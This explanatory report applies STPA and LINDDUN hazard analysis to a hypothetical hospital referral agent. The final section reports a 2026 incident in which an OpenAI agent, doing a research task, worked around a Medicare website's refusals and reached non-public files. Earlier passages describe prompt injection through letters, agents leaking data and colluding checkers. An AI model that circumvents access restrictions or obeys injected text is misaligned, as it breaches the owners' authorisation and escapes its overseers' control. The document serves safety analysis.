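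LINDDUN is a method for finding privacy problems in software. Analysts draw how data flows through a system and check the flows against a list of seven types of threat, whose initials make up the name. The definitions below follow *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026). The examples are invented for the referral agent, and none requires an attacker.

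| Threat type | Meaning | Example without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Combining data to learn more about a person or group | The supplier keeps the text of several referrals, which together show that a patient is having fertility treatment |
| Identifying | Learning who the data is about | An engineer testing the agent on logs without names recognises a neighbour by her rare disease |
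| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute a claim to a person, who then can't deny it | The agent copies a patient's remark about his drinking into the letter, with the date |
| Detecting | Deducing from observation that a person is involved | A receptionist sees a booking at an HIV clinic |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, processing or sharing too much | A knee referral includes psychiatric history |
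| Unawareness and unintervenability | Telling people too little, or giving them too little control | The patient doesn't know that an AI company receives her record |
| Non-compliance | Departing from law, standards or good practice | The supplier keeps the text for longer than the contract allows |

Data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance mostly come from how the organisation behaves, so a team that looks only for intruders will probably miss them. Linking, identifying and detecting require someone to learn something, but that person may be an employee doing their job, such as a receptionist. An attacker can exploit most of these weaknesses too. Liao and colleagues note that an agent may expose private files because someone misled it, it malfunctioned or it was poorly designed.

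Non-repudiation conflicts with L-4. The hospital wants a log that proves who approved a letter, but LINDDUN classifies such proof as a possible threat to the person it concerns. In an example from Liao and colleagues, a company's chatbot keeps voice recordings and session identifiers, so employees cannot plausibly deny having made a sensitive request. The hospital can reduce the conflict by logging what staff and the agent decided and which parts of the record they relied on, but not everything the patient said.

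LINDDUN predates generative AI, so Liao and colleagues adapted it. They reviewed published research on privacy in generative AI, and three researchers found 127 threats in a human-resources chatbot. The team then changed three of LINDDUN's seven threat types and added 100 examples. Under data disclosure, they added fabrication, where a model invents personal data and people treat it as accurate. A diagnosis invented by the referral agent would also corrupt the record and could harm the patient. Under unawareness, they added the difficulty of correcting or erasing invented data, and interference with people's decisions. Their additions to non-compliance cover the EU AI Act and AI standards.

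They then applied the adapted version to an assistant that books travel and writes messages for its user. Of the 98 threats they found, 9 came from the new material, which suggests that analysts of ordinary software would already recognise most of an agent's privacy problems. The counts cover only part of the assistant, because the team skipped the parts that didn't involve generative AI or that the chatbot analysis had covered. The researchers tested their own framework, with two industry practitioners reviewing the results, and they report no analysis of the assistant with the old version for comparison.

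The published literature is a poor substitute for this exercise. In their review, about 45% of the papers dealt with users getting private data out of a model's output, and only 13% dealt with agents exposing data to outside tools or other systems, which is the larger concern for a hospital agent.

STPA-Priv, a version of STPA that Stuart Shapiro proposed in 2016, traces privacy threats to the commands that cause them, whereas LINDDUN only finds the threats. STPA-Priv needs a separate list of privacy problems to start from, and there are several to choose from. *Privacy Risk Analysis Based on System Control Structures* (2016) notes that privacy, unlike security, has multiple risk models, including LINDDUN.

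Mindermann, Riedel and colleagues (2017), in *Exploratory Study of the Privacy Extension for System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA-Priv)*, tried the method on a glucose meter for children with diabetes. The meter was part of a game that recorded each reading with its time and place. Parents, doctors, an insurer, the manufacturer, other players and urban planners looking for unhealthy places would each receive some of the data. They used LINDDUN's types to find twelve unwanted outcomes, none of which requires anyone to break in. In one, the insurer sees detailed readings because a family returned the meter without deleting its contents. In another, players guess a child's state of health from the high scores.

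STPA-Priv renames losses "adverse consequences" and hazards "vulnerabilities". Mindermann and colleagues explain that STPA's losses had always concerned death, injury or expensive equipment, whereas privacy violations mainly cause embarrassment and emotional damage. Leveson and Thomas have since included leaks of sensitive information among the losses, so the new names are no longer necessary. They are also confusing, because NIST's glossary defines a "vulnerability" as a weakness. A hospital can keep STPA's own terms and list disclosure and injury together as losses.

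Mindermann and colleagues found the method hard to apply because the literature lacked guidance on choosing a list of threats or drawing a control structure for privacy. They were also unsure whether STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action suited privacy. They had not yet compared the results with those of LINDDUN alone, so the study does not show how much STPA-Priv adds. Using LINDDUN's threat types as prompts within ordinary STPA seems reasonable, but the only evidence for it is one brief demonstration.

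### Writing hazards as system states

A system state counts as a hazard only if the designers never want the system to be in it. Leveson and Thomas give "aircraft in flight" as an example of a state that is not a hazard. A flying aircraft can crash, but it has to fly to serve its purpose. "The agent has access to patient records" is not a hazard either, because the agent needs that access to write a referral.

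The system here includes the agent, the gateway, the hospital's records and booking software, and the staff who use them. Each constraint requires the opposite of its hazard.

| Hazard | Can lead to | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: A patient who needs a specialist has no correct referral in the time their condition allows | L-1 | Every such patient must have a correct referral in that time |
| H-2: Patient data is where someone not entitled to it can read it | L-1, L-2 | Only people and organisations entitled to patient data may be able to read it |
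| H-3: A patient's record contains a false entry or another person's data | L-1, L-3 | Every entry must be true and about that patient |
| H-4: An action has taken effect without a reliable record of who or what decided on it | L-4 | The system must record who or what decided on each action before it takes effect |

A hazard can exist without a loss. If a letter sits unopened in the wrong clinic's inbox, the system is in H-2, but the hospital may still recall the letter in time. In the worst case, the patient's violent former partner works at that clinic and learns her new address, which is why H-2 can lead to L-1. A single false entry is H-3. It leads to L-3 if nobody corrects it and staff copy it into other documents until they can't tell which version is right.

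Suppose a team had instead written:

*The LLM hallucinates and unintentionally discloses patient data in an unsafe way.*

This wording names only one component, the LLM, and one cause, hallucination. An analyst using it would overlook a letter that quotes the psychiatric history accurately, or a clerk who enters the wrong address for a clinic. "Unsafe" is circular, because the hazards are supposed to define what is unsafe. "Unintentionally" excludes deliberate disclosure, so the security team would need a separate list. Leveson and Thomas warn against all these mistakes. Removing them leaves H-2, "patient data is where someone not entitled to it can read it", which covers every cause, accidental or deliberate.

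A missing safeguard is also not a hazard. One of the hazards Hong and colleagues list is "System lacks a centralized dashboard or knowledge repository" for monitoring. By Leveson and Thomas's criteria this is a missing solution, and listing it distracts the team from asking what would go unnoticed without a dashboard. Constraints can also assume a solution too early. For example, "The gateway must block letters that contain psychiatric notes" commits the team to a design before anyone has considered removing the agent's access to those notes.

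Some constraints should cover what happens after prevention fails. For H-2, the hospital could add a constraint that staff must detect when data reaches someone not entitled to it and limit how far it spreads.

Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with about seven to ten hazards at most and splitting them later if necessary. To split H-2, the team lists what it must control to prevent that hazard. For the referral agent, the list is who receives the data, how much they receive and how long they keep it. Each item gives a narrower hazard, such as "a recipient holds more of the record than the referral needs".

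### Who directs whom

In a control structure, downward arrows show commands, upward arrows show feedback, and sideways arrows show information passed between parties when neither directs the other. The table below describes the referral agent's control structure, from the regulator down to the gateway.

| Controller | Commands it can give | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Orders the hospital to change or stop what it does with the data | Incident reports, complaints |
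| Hospital management | Sets the agent's instructions, its tools, the gateway's rules and the supplier's contract | Logs, complaints, notices from the supplier |
| Model supplier | Trains and replaces the model, sets its built-in safeguards | Usage data, and any faults the hospital reports |
| Clinician | Starts the agent, approves or rejects each letter | The draft letter and the recipient's name |
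| Agent | Calls the four tools | Results and refusals |
| Tool gateway | Passes each call on or refuses it | The call, the clinician's approval, results from the hospital's software |

The records, booking and messaging software come below the gateway and carry out the calls. The specialist is to one side because the hospital sends him information but doesn't direct him.

Leveson and Thomas stress that being able to give a command does not mean it will be followed. Management can instruct the agent to leave out psychiatric history, and the model may still include it. The gateway is below the agent and receives its calls, but it can properly refuse them because management sets its rules. In this design the clinician's approval also goes straight to the gateway, so the agent cannot falsely claim that she approved a letter.

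The hospital influences the supplier only through a contract, and a notice that the model has changed might go unread.

GPs' letters are harder to place on the diagram. A GP has no authority over the agent, so the letter is drawn as a sideways arrow. But the letter could contain a prompt injection, which would act as a command to the agent, so the team should mark the arrow for the security analysis.

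Drawing the structure can reveal a flaw before the team has analysed any commands. Here, the clinician sees the letter but not the note that the agent adds afterwards, so she cannot prevent H-3. Nobody else on the diagram checks the note either.

Leveson and Thomas use each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. In their aviation example, a brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs a signal, such as wheel speed, to detect the skid. The clinician is responsible for stopping letters that contain more than the specialist needs, so she must know what the agent took from the record and why. The draft alone may not show this. The design should show her which parts of the record each paragraph came from, using the gateway's log rather than the agent's own account.

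### Why reading a record is a control action

When an agent uses `read_record`, it sends a call down and information comes back up. Because the call changes nothing in the record, an analyst can easily draw `read_record` as feedback only, and will then never ask when the call would be unsafe.

The call also sends the patient's data outside the hospital, because the loop passes the record's text to the model on the supplier's servers before the agent starts writing the letter. The loop normally sends the same text again at every later step. A gateway that checks only `send_referral` can keep the psychiatric history from the specialist but not from the supplier, which has already received it.

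Mindermann and colleagues treated a similar flow in the glucose meter as a control action, "send analytics data". They judged it unsafe for privacy when the user did not know about the analytics or when the data included blood sugar values. Liao and colleagues described the corresponding problem in their chatbot. When it forwards employees' questions to an outside AI provider, the provider could build profiles of the employees for advertising or resale.

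Sending a record to the supplier is a loss only if the supplier isn't entitled to receive it. If the law and the contract allow the supplier to process patient data for referrals, it is entitled to the parts of a record that a referral needs, but not to the rest of that record or to the record of a patient whom nobody is referring. The same call can therefore be safe or unsafe depending on whose record it opens and how much of it, so the team should examine it like any other command.

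If the hospital ran the model on its own machines, a `read_record` call would no longer send data to a supplier. The call would still be a control action, because it would put the record in the context window, where the agent could copy it into the next letter.

### What outsiders add to the map

Hospital staff could have drawn the structure above without outside help. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) looks at what happens when outsiders help. The researchers studied Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. It applies rules that people wrote from the law and is not an LLM. The researchers wanted to know how much of the surrounding system people could reconstruct from Avola's entry in the city's public register of algorithms.

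The eight participants were four city staff, two staff of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two people from civil society organisations. The researchers interviewed the city staff, drew a first map, and held a workshop on the register with the outsiders. Six of the eight then joined one of two three-hour mapping workshops, one for city staff and one for outsiders. Each person spent 40 minutes alone with a printed map and 11 questions, then discussed the map with the group. The researchers merged the six maps and did the STPA themselves.

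City staff added to the map the politicians who commission and approve the tool. The civil society staff added ways to complain outside the city's procedure, such as through the data protection authority or the courts. They also asked whether the risk assessments still applied to the version of the software in use. The ombudsman's staff added the least, mainly organisations that could support citizens. One staff member called the link between citizen and caseworker "the only human connection" on the map. The ombudsman's staff also doubted that such maps suited their work.

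Several of these remarks went into the loss scenarios. One of the ombudsman's staff had raised out-of-date personal data. In the resulting scenario, the tool works from old data, the caseworker trusts its recommendation, and an eligible citizen loses benefits. The citizen complains, but the city may handle each complaint separately, so nobody notices a pattern or asks the developer for a correction. The city's rights assessment, which the researchers obtained, described the errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

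De Troya and colleagues conclude that the outside participants helped them find hazards they could not have seen from the register alone. That is believable, but they also had interviews and internal documents and did no separate analysis without the outsiders, so the study can't show how much the outsiders contributed. It covers one tool in one city, and neither the developers nor citizens who had applied for benefits took part.

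A hospital can still try the exercise, since each workshop took only an afternoon. A patient advocate who is shown the diagram of the referral agent's control structure might well ask what happens to a complaint about a misdirected letter. Complaints reach hospital management, but nobody on the diagram is responsible for comparing them or reporting patterns to the supplier.

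## Finding unsafe actions and their accidental causes

Once the control structure is drawn, the team analysing the referral agent can look for unsafe commands (STPA's third step) and their causes (its fourth). The six commands to examine are the agent's four tool calls, the clinician's approval and the gateway's refusal. Accidents, as well as attackers, could make many of them unsafe.

### Six commands, four ways to go wrong

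The team considers four types of unsafe control action (UCA) for each command, which gives 24 slots. A slot can hold several UCAs or none.

For the illustrative agent, the hazards are a patient without a correct referral in time (H-1), patient data where someone not entitled to it can read it (H-2), a false or misplaced entry in a record (H-3), and an action with no reliable record of who decided on it (H-4). The four slots for `send_referral` look like this:

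| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The agent does not call `send_referral` when the clinician has approved a letter for a patient who needs the specialist | H-1 |
| Given | UCA-2: The agent calls `send_referral` when the letter misstates the patient's current medication | H-1 |
| Given | UCA-3: The agent calls `send_referral` when the letter contains parts of the record that the specialist does not need | H-2 |
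| Wrong time or order | UCA-4: The agent calls `send_referral` later than the patient's condition allows | H-1 |
| Wrong time or order | UCA-5: The agent calls `send_referral` before the clinician has approved the final text | H-4 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable: sending is a single event | None |

UCA-5 belongs in the table even though the gateway should refuse such a call, because this UCA is the reason for having that rule.

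Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, divides a well-written unsafe control action (UCA) into the controller, the type of unsafe action, the command, the context and a link to a hazard. A reviewer should check the context first. Without it, "The agent sends a referral" only describes the agent's job. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe, so the danger has to come from the context.

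They reserve the fourth type for commands that continue over time, such as braking, so `send_referral` has no entry there. If a fault cuts off the letter's second page, the agent's command was sound but was carried out incorrectly, which is a problem for step four. The clinician's approval does have an entry under the fourth type, because it stays in force until the letter goes out. If the agent changes the letter before then, the approval has lasted too long.

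Here is one UCA for each of the other five commands:

| Command | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| `read_record` | The agent opens the record of another patient with the same name | H-2 |
| `book_appointment` | The agent does not book an appointment when the referral is urgent | H-1 |
| `write_note` | The agent notes that the referral has gone out when sending has failed | H-3 |
| Clinician's approval | The approval stays in force when the agent has changed the letter | H-4 |
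| Gateway's refusal | The gateway refuses a correct letter when the patient needs urgent treatment | H-1 |

Tightening the gateway's rules to prevent H-2 can cause H-1, but a team can easily overlook the gateway's refusal because the gateway is there for safety.

An analyst who has drawn `read_record` as feedback won't have a row for it in the table of unsafe actions. Leveson and Thomas say that such mistakes usually do little damage, because in step four the analyst looks for missing and delayed feedback and so finds the same problems. Step four does find a record the agent reads too late, but it is less likely to find one the agent should never have opened, because that feedback arrived promptly and correctly, and the problem was that the agent received it.

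### Tracing one unsafe action to its causes

In a constructed example of UCA-2, the letter with the wrong medication, a patient started taking warfarin, a blood thinner, last week. The agent's letter asks a surgeon to remove a mole and says that the patient takes no regular medication. The surgeon operates, and the patient bleeds heavily.

Thomas sorts the possible explanations into four classes, according to where the control loop went wrong:

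- The controller had correct information but made a bad decision.
- The controller's information was wrong or missing.
- The controller gave a sound command, which got lost or altered on the way.
- The command arrived intact, but whatever received it did something else.

The agent's information could have been out of date. Suppose the agent read the record on Monday, a colleague prescribed warfarin on Wednesday, and the clinician approved the letter on Thursday. The letter was correct when the agent wrote it but out of date when the clinician approved it. The records software could also have failed to retrieve the medication list, returned an empty one, and reported success. The agent would see the same empty list for a patient who takes no medication. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, notes that tools can fail even when the model calls them correctly, and that developers often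 blame these failures on the model's reasoning.

But the information could also have been correct. Perhaps the record listed warfarin but also contained a letter from 2019 saying that she had stopped taking it, and the agent treated the old letter as current. Bellay and colleagues describe a similar weakness, in which an agent sticks to what it learned in training even when it is given newer information. Or perhaps the hospital told the agent to "include relevant medication", and the agent left out warfarin because it considered the drug irrelevant to moles. Vinay warns that a model given an ambiguous instruction tends to choose one interpretation without asking. In that case, the remedy is to rewrite the instruction, since a better model might still choose the wrong interpretation.

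Thomas uses the Mars Polar Lander to show why analysts should consider bad decisions made on correct information. An analyst can ask why the software would shut off the engines if the touchdown signal correctly showed that the lander was still in the air. This question reveals a requirement missing from the real software, that it must not shut off the engines without an active landing signal. According to Thomas, the safety assessment overlooked the omission because it relied on methods for finding failures. Asking the same question about the mole letter reveals that nobody told the agent to list blood thinners in every surgical referral.

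The clinician could still have stopped the letter, but she approved it without reading it. She was running late, the last forty letters had been fine, and nothing on the page showed that a drug was missing. Her approval was also an unsafe control action, so the team should record it under step three and trace its causes separately.

Finally, the messaging software may have sent an earlier draft, even though the agent wrote a correct letter and the clinician read and approved it.

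Only two of these causes, the empty list and the earlier draft, involve software that failed. Thomas requires analysts to consider causes with and without a failure. Analysts can find them quickly by asking people who know the system, which took under 15 minutes in one real project. They can be more thorough by examining each part of the controller, including its responsibilities, its decision rules, its picture of the process and how it updates that picture. Thomas reports from tests of his own method that the full procedure often finds unknown flaws but takes longer to teach.

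In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) provide prompts about AI for each part of the loop, which a team could use as a checklist. They stress that a hazard can arise even when every AI in a system behaves exactly as its developers trained it. They demonstrate the prompts on one example, an intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats, and don't cover systems with several agents.

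### Causes particular to language models

Out-of-date records and hurried clinicians would cause trouble with any software. Other causes come from the language model.

When a field is missing, a language model may fill the gap with something plausible, whereas an ordinary program usually leaves a blank or reports an error. Bellay and colleagues give the example of a healthcare agent that makes up a patient's symptoms and recommends treatment she doesn't need. Vinay adds that when the output goes to other software instead of a person, nothing marks the text as invented, so later steps treat it as fact. Models also leave things out, which is harder to catch because a reader will notice that a drug is missing only if she already knows about it.

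Some of the best evidence on both problems comes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that doctors in a large US hospital system made about one scribe's notes between June 2024 and October 2025. The data covered 50,123 consultations by 470 doctors, but only 55 doctors left written comments, on 467 consultations. The team removed 77 comments that did not concern safety and used software to group the other 390 by topic.

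The largest group of comments (72, or 18.5%) was about medication, such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses. Another 59 were mostly about missing parts of a discussion, such as one about surgery. A further 37 were about misattribution, including confusion between patients' and caregivers' histories. The referral agent could make the same mistake by recording a mother's illness as her daughter's, which would be H-3.

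The study is useful for adding causes to a list but not for ranking them, because these figures are not error rates. Doctors commented on 0.93% of consultations, but 415 of the doctors never commented, and Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct a mistake without reporting it. One doctor wrote 151 of the comments, and 67 comments about sleep medicine seem to come mainly from a single specialist. In a separate survey, some doctors said the scribe made fewer slips than people who type while they listen.

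A model can also produce different letters from the same record, because it chooses its words partly at random. A change in spelling or phrasing can alter the result too, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute. One successful test therefore proves little. If the agent got a particular letter wrong in one run out of 50, and each run was independent, there would be about a two-in-three chance that 20 test runs would all succeed (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

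Vinay notes that no error message appears when earlier instructions drop out of the context window, because the model can't see the missing text. A patient's long history and many scanned letters could fill the window and push out the instruction to omit psychiatric notes. Patients with the most complicated records would therefore be most at risk of having those notes disclosed.

The supplier can also replace the model without any change on the hospital's side. An update can break behaviour that had been stable, so Reid and colleagues say that any updated agent needs retesting. The hospital must first know about the update. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses an LLM to help write hazard analyses. The UCAs included an unlogged model call and two documents attributed to different model versions without anyone noticing. Similar gaps in the referral agent's logs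 would lead to H-4, because the hospital could not show which model wrote a letter.

### How much depends on what the model reads

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had marked the wrong answers that could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement if a doctor acted on them, and choosing one of these was a high-risk error. Such an error counted as dangerous overconfidence if the model mostly kept to its answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

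| What the model received | Correct answers | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search by an agent | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

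In the sixth condition, the researchers filled the context window with search results, and accuracy hardly changed, at 74.0%.

The clinician's explanation shows the most that good evidence could help, since its author knew the right answer, and no hospital can supply evidence written with that knowledge. But real patient records contain many distracting sentences, and a single one raised high-risk errors by about a third while accuracy fell by less than two points.

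The multi-step search is closest to how an agent works. It produced more correct answers than the single search, but its rate of high-risk errors was also slightly higher, by 0.7 points. A hospital that compared only accuracy would therefore have picked the worse option for safety. The search produced one report per question, which all the models then read, so the models did not act as agents themselves.

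Repeating a question was a poor way to detect these errors, because after the multi-step search the models' answers were almost as consistent when they made a high-risk error (93.0 out of 100) as when they were right (96.8). An agent can therefore be wrong even if it always gives the same answer, though variation between runs is also a problem.

The errors were also concentrated in a few questions. On the 15 worst, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error when given only the question, so switching models would often not have helped. Across the experiment, the condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family for 8%. The rates probably don't apply to today's strongest models, because Wind and colleagues tested only models that people can run on their own hardware. For the referral agent, the results suggest that checking what `read_record`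 returns may prevent more harm than buying a better model.

### Why a clinician approves a bad letter

The clinician's approval is the last human check on a letter, so the team should analyse it as carefully as the agent's calls. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, included the clinician in their analysis of software that suggests a diagnosis from medical data. They examined five control actions, such as the clinician verifying the diagnosis, and found 12 UCAs and 22 loss scenarios.

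In some of the UCAs, the clinician accepts the diagnosis without checking it properly, often because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. In another, she ignores the software's advice entirely. In one loss scenario, she misreads a technically correct explanation because it doesn't fit how she thinks about the case. All of these could happen with the referral agent. For example, a clinician who distrusts it might rewrite every letter, which would delay urgent referrals.

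The analysis has two weaknesses that reviewers should look for in other hazard analyses. It lists over-reliance on the software as a hazard, although over-reliance is one person's behaviour and a cause of hazards. It also excludes poor data and faults in the algorithm, so it can't cover cases where a careful clinician checks a diagnosis against a faulty image.

Hagiwara and colleagues also propose warning the clinician when different methods of explaining the software's diagnosis disagree. They tested the idea on 40 skin images. Two of the methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced the diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highlighted areas overlapped by only 0.13 on average, and the researchers treat 0.4 or less as low agreement. Their example of a case that should prompt a second look scored 0.363, well above the average. A warning based on these two methods would therefore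 appear on almost every image, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. The researchers have not yet tested the interface with clinicians.

### Disclosure in ordinary tasks

UCA-3, the letter that contains too much of the record, can happen simply because the agent is thorough. Researchers often judge such disclosures by contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flowing in line with the norms of its setting. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five features that define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information, and the terms of the transfer. Analysts can use the same features to write the context of a UCA, such as the recipient and the type of information for UCA-3.

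*CI-Work* (2026) tested nine models on office tasks. Its 125 scenarios normally included four pieces of information the task required and four sensitive ones each. The models broke privacy norms at rates from 15.80% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87% for Grok-3. GPT-5.2 helped generate the test material and judged the results, so its errors could affect both.

*Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents on everyday requests in a simulated workspace with six applications. No one tried to trick them, but 12 leaked data in more than half of the scenarios, and some of the agents that were best at the tasks were among those that leaked most. The researchers made the scenarios harder than typical requests and warn that the rates don't estimate the risk in real use. Their countermeasures reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and also made the agents more useful, so much of the leakage was probably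 unnecessary for the work.

Newer models can still disclose too much. *AgentCIScope*, from October 2026, includes an example in which an HR employee asks an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to email an update about a job candidate, and the agent discloses information it should have withheld. The paper found that agents are much better at withholding explicit identifiers, such as credit card numbers, than contextual details, such as someone's personal preferences. Some of the tests used instructions that the researchers had optimised to produce more leaks, so the results don't measure how often agents leak information in everyday use. But they suggest that a filter that only searches letters for identity numbers would miss the disclosures the agent is most likely to make.

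A team should check what the researchers counted as a leak before using any of these figures. According to *PrivacyFlow*, the earlier benchmark AgentDAM counts any use of the sensitive data as a leak, regardless of who receives it. By that standard, telling a surgeon about a patient's warfarin could count as a leak. *PrivacyFlow* also reports finding no earlier benchmark that follows one agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment. The referral agent would handle one patient after another, and any notes it kept could carry data from one patient's letter into the next.

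### What several cooperating agents add

Suppose the hospital replaces the referral agent with four agents. One summarises the record, one writes the letter, one checks it and one books the appointment. Reid and colleagues describe six ways agents under one organisation's control can fail together. The hospital examples below are invented.

| Failure mode | How it works | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
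| Cascading reliability failure | Other agents accept one agent's error and build on it | The summary changes a dose from 2.5 mg to 25 mg, and the letter repeats it |
| Communication failure | Agents interpret the same words differently | "Follow-up arranged" refers to a blood test, but the booking agent takes it to mean the specialist's appointment and books nothing |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on the same or similar models have the same blind spots | The writer and the checker misread the same abbreviation |
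| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them | The checker flags a diagnosis, then drops the objection when the writer repeats it |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent works from wrong assumptions about what the others know or will do | The summary omits an allergy as if the writer could look it up, but the writer has no access to the record |
| Mixed motives | Agents meet their own targets at the expense of the overall task | The booking agent, told to minimise waiting times, picks a clinic that doesn't treat the condition |

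Monoculture and conformity can both make the checker agree with a wrong letter, but they need different remedies. Monoculture comes from how the hospital built the agents, so using a different model for the checker may help, although models from different suppliers often share training data. Conformity arises when the agents communicate, so having the checker read the record before the letter may help.

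Some evidence suggests that similar errors are a problem in practice. When Wind and colleagues had groups of three models vote, all three chose the same wrong answer to 5.9% of the questions when they had no evidence and 6.5% after a single search. A hospital that treated unanimous agreement as proof would have accepted these answers.

*Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to reveal sensitive information after seeing other agents do so. *Loose Lips* (2026) notes that earlier tests found new routes for leaks in systems with several agents. In the hospital, the summary might contain psychiatric history that the writer correctly leaves out of the letter. But if the booking agent also receives the summary, it could copy the history into the comments field of the booking form. The gateway checks tool calls, so it would not detect the history passing from one agent to another.

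Splitting the work also makes the analysis larger. Whenever one agent can direct another, the team has a new control action with four more slots to fill. Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers work in parallel on the same process, each may assume that the other is dealing with a problem. This could easily happen with the checker and the clinician. The clinician may read less carefully because the checker has passed the letter, and the checker may be set to pass doubtful letters because a clinician will read them.

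Reid and colleagues illustrate the six failure modes with invented cases and do not estimate how severe the consequences would be. They also assume that one organisation controls all the agents, which would be false if the specialist's clinic used its own agent to read referrals. They judge that more complex arrangements of agents are more exposed to failure, and that a system that works like a single agent is exposed mainly to cascading errors. If one agent can do the job, the hospital can avoid most of the other failure modes by not adding more.

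## Separating accidental causes from attacks

Misread letters, empty medication lists and hurried approvals can harm a patient without anyone meaning to. Someone could also deliberately make the illustrative referral agent send a bad letter, so the team needs to look for adversarial causes as well as accidental ones. A cause is accidental if it would still exist when nobody intended harm or unauthorised access, and adversarial if it would not.

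The same hazard can have both accidental and malicious causes, so the question sorts causes rather than hazards. Suppose a referral letter goes to an address unrelated to the clinic. This is H-2 (patient data where someone not entitled to it can read it). A clerk may have mistyped the clinic's address in the hospital's directory, or someone may have changed it to an address they control. The hazard is the same in both cases, but the hospital needs to respond differently to each.

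| | The clerk mistyped the address | Someone changed the address on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Useful evidence | How often directory entries turn out to be wrong | Who can edit the directory, and what they could gain |
| Who should lead | The Clinical Safety Officer, with the staff who keep the directory | The security team |
| Countermeasure | The clerk types each new address twice | A second person confirms each change with the clinic by phone |

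Typing an address twice catches most slips, but it does nothing about a person who types the false address twice.

Failure rates also mean less when someone causes the failures on purpose. If a software fault garbles one address in 10,000, the hospital can expect about one stray letter per 10,000 sent. A person who works out what triggers the fault can set it off whenever they like.

Some measures work against both accidental causes and attacks. For example, an agent without access to psychiatric notes cannot send them, either by mistake or because of an attacker. The team should probably prefer such measures where practical, because they still work if the team has misclassified a cause.

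The distinction between accidents and attacks matters less once data has leaked. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it, so both misdirected letters can count. The hospital must report either one to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

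### Cases that are hard to sort

Suppose a GP ends a letter with a note to the hospital's secretary, asking her to disregard his last letter and copy all correspondence to the district nurse. The hospital's LLM agent reads the note as an instruction and sends the nurse a letter about the patient's psychiatric treatment. This works the same way as prompt injection, but the GP was writing to a person and meant no harm, so the cause is accidental. A filter that looks for attacks could easily miss such a polite and sensible request. But the hospital can search its old letters to see how common these notes are, which it can't do for an attack that nobody has tried yet.

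Snooping by staff is harder to classify. A doctor who is curious about her neighbour's hospital stay might start a referral for him so that the agent opens his record. She has a valid login and wishes him no harm, but the cause is adversarial because she intends access that she knows she isn't allowed. If only intent to harm counted, snooping would be classified as an accident. Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, also list employees who misuse their legitimate access among the threats.

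The same doctor might instead open his record because he shares a name with her patient, or because she mistakenly believes that staff may look up anyone. Both causes are accidental. An analyst planning ahead doesn't have to guess what any real doctor was thinking, because all three causes are possible and belong on the list.

A careless request is accidental too. A doctor in a hurry to get a patient treated might tell the agent to send the surgeon everything the hospital has. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar request to a data agent, an LLM agent that queries databases and writes reports. A user asks for a guide to every tax table, with sample rows, and the agent returns taxpayers' personal records because it connects through a shared account that can read more than the user can. The paper presents this as an attack, but a new employee could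 type the same words innocently, and someone reading the log afterwards might not be able to tell which it was.

### An agent that broke in without orders

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered parts of an Australian government website without permission. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test of its models' abilities. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent worked around the restrictions.

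*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said the agent had reached only aggregate statistics and internal file names. Neither the company nor the government had found evidence that it reached patient records, but in late September the investigation was continuing, and officials were checking whether the agent had accessed three other systems.

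OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August during a review of its agents' activity, prompted partly by a separate July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It told the Australian government on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

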